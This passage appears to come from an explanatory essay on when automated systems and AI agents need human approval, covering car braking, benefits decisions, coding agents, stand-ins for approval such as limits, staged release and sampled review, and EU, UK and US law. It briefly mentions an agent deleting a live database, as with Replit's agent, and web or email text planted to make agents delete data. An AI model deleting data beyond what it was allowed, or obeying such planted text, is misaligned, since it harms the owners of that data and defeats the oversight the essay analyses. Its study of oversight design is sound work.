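The rule works worst for braking. It lets the car brake by itself only if a second sensor can confirm that something is in the road. Otherwise the car may only advise the driver, which is useless one second before an impact. Ghanem says that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone. The criteria also leave out the harm of waiting for confirmation, which can be worse than the harm of acting wrongly because the car keeps moving. Uber's test car in Tempe lost a second this way.

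A benefits agency has plenty of time. A wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, and back pay doesn't restore the tenancy. Michigan's program had no way to check intent, so under Ghanem's rule it could have recommended a finding of fraud but not made one. Wrongly granting a claim mostly costs the agency money, and the agency can correct the next payment. An agency could therefore let software grant the clear cases and send every refusal to a person. It would still have to watch for overpayments, since a demand to repay months of benefits can also ruin a household.

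A person should approve an agent's command to delete a live database that has no backup. If engineers have a backup and have tested restoring it, the agent could delete within set limits, and it needs no permission to delete a disposable copy. Engineers can therefore make it safer for an agent to act without approval by providing backups or disposable copies, even if the agent itself is no better. An agent that reads web pages or emails may also come across text written to make it delete something. As with Replit's agent, only a block in the software would reliably stop the command.

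Ghanem's rule has two conflicting results for a reminder. It requires approval because nobody can unsend a message, but it also allows the reminder to go out within limits because it meets all the other conditions for acting freely. The second result is the sensible one, because a receptionist who had to approve 5,000 dental reminders one at a time would soon stop reading them. However, sending all 5,000 patients the wrong date would no longer be a small harm, so someone should approve the template.

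### What can stand in for approval

Each of the following measures weakens one of the premises behind the claim that an error costs more without approval.

| Measure | Premise it weakens | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain: the machine works only in certain places, files or tasks | The machine carries out its wrong outputs | Errors inside the boundary |
| Minimal risk condition: the machine stops safely when something is wrong | The error may repeat | Faults it doesn't detect, and unsafe places to stop |
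| Limit on size or spending | The error may repeat, if the limit covers the total | Many small errors, if it covers only each action |
| Staged release: a few machines get the new version first | The error may repeat | Rare errors |
| Undo | Nobody can fully undo the harm | Somebody has to notice the error |
| Approval only for uncertain or severe cases | The machine carries out its wrong outputs | Confident errors in cases that seem minor |

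A bounded domain reduces risk differently for a software agent than for a car. An agent confined to one folder may still try to delete another, but the command fails. A car confined to dry weather can still act on its mistakes, but it probably makes fewer of them, so the main benefit for cars is a lower error rate.

Stopping helps only if the machine detects a problem and stops somewhere safe. The Cruise taxi caused harm while coming to a stop, and stationary cars caused problems in San Francisco.

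Limits on single actions would have done little to protect Knight Capital, which lost only about $115 a trade on average. A limit on the total across all trades could have ended the trading early. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the SEC found that the firm had not connected this limit to any automatic control on its overall exposure.

Staged release catches common errors much better than rare ones. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin about 1.5 times a week. If only one car in twenty there had received the faulty version, the expected rate would have been about one violation every 13 weeks. A four-week trial would have had about a 74 per cent chance of ending without a violation.

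People normally have to find an error before they can undo it, but one of Ghanem's examples avoids this. Security software blocks an internet address that seems to be attacking, and the block expires by itself. If the address belonged to a customer, she regains access even if nobody ever notices the mistake.

Ghanem also suggests that people inspect a sample of the machine's actions afterwards. Suppose they look at 5 per cent. If the same error affects 100 actions, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

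1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

If reviewers spot-check 5 per cent of actions, an error that happens once has a 5 per cent chance of being inspected, and by then it has taken effect. Spot checks can therefore limit repeated errors but can't prevent a single disastrous one. Ghanem predicts that when there are very many actions, inspecting a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is plausible because Claude Code's testers refused so few dangerous commands after their fiftieth approval request.

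Requiring approval only for selected cases keeps the number of requests low enough for people to read them, but the weak point is how the machine selects those cases. A rule based on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty misses errors made with high confidence and, as the power cut showed, can cause all the machines to request approval at once. A rule based on the type of action, such as every deletion or every payment above $10,000, doesn't depend on that estimate.

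For long tasks, Li and colleagues advise a check before any irreversible action, and calculate how far apart the other checks may be. If each step is right with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were, and the agent should reach the next check without an error with probability *τ*, the greatest spacing is

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*,

rounded down. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step, with a target of 90 per cent, needs a check every ten steps.

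The result also depends on how good the checks are. In one of their examples, an agent takes 100 steps at 95 per cent reliability, with a check every 13 steps. If each check has a 99 per cent chance of correcting any error, the chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent. At the Claude Code testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, that upper limit would be about 99 per cent.

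### What the law requires

Four well-known sets of rules on human control differ in when a person has to be involved.

| Rule | Approval of each decision | Ability to intervene | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | Required | Overseers must be able to reverse an output |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must take a real part, unless an exception applies | Not a separate requirement | A right to human review under the main exceptions |
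| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not required | A person on board may have to take over when the car asks | Inspectors can investigate incidents |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Not required for each attack | Operators must be able to deactivate the system | Relies mainly on review before use |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, including software that decides on public benefits or assesses people's credit. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires designers to make it possible for people to monitor such a system, override or reverse its output, stop it "in a safe state", and stay aware of automation bias. The oversight must suit the risk, so a regulator might conclude that a particular use needs approval, but the article explicitly requires approval in only one case. If a system identifies someone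 remotely from their face or another physical trait, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for the police and border control.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

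Even then, Article 14 won't bind carmakers directly. For motor vehicles and trains, whose laws are listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, the Act leaves most requirements to the rules specific to each industry.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to a general requirement for approval. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, people have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the person has given express consent, a contract makes the decision necessary, or a law authorises it. With consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, so a human may review it afterwards instead of approving it beforehand.

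Under European regulators' guidance on this article, a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. A nurse who confirmed every dose without reading it would therefore not satisfy the article, if it applied to her. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it. The court in effect asked whether the prediction had already determined the lender's choice.

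The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop these changes. The wider package was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Britain has already loosened its own version through a 2025 Act that allows most automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention afterwards.

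Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes nearly the opposite approach to Article 22. It defines a car as driving itself only if no person is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to stepping in immediately, so a company can't qualify for the scheme by putting an attentive supervisor behind the wheel. The government authorises the driving feature in advance, much as the autonomy certificates proposed for AI agents would cover an agent rather than each of its actions. The safety principles behind these authorisations must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. Some features need a person on board who can take over when the car prompts them. For cars without such a person, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have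 the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

The Pentagon issued the American directive, numbered 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to switch the weapon on, without anyone having to approve each attack. If the weapon can't keep to the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden, large attacks that leave no time for approval, as long as the weapons don't select people as targets.

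These laws follow Ghanem's criteria only loosely. Time seems to have mattered a good deal, since the rules for cars and weapons, the two fast machines, both put the human decision before the machine is switched on. Reversibility counts for less, since Article 22 gives more protection against a wrong credit refusal, which a lender can often correct, than the directive gives against a missile launch. None of the four laws would require a coding agent to get anyone's approval before deleting a company's only copy of its stock records.
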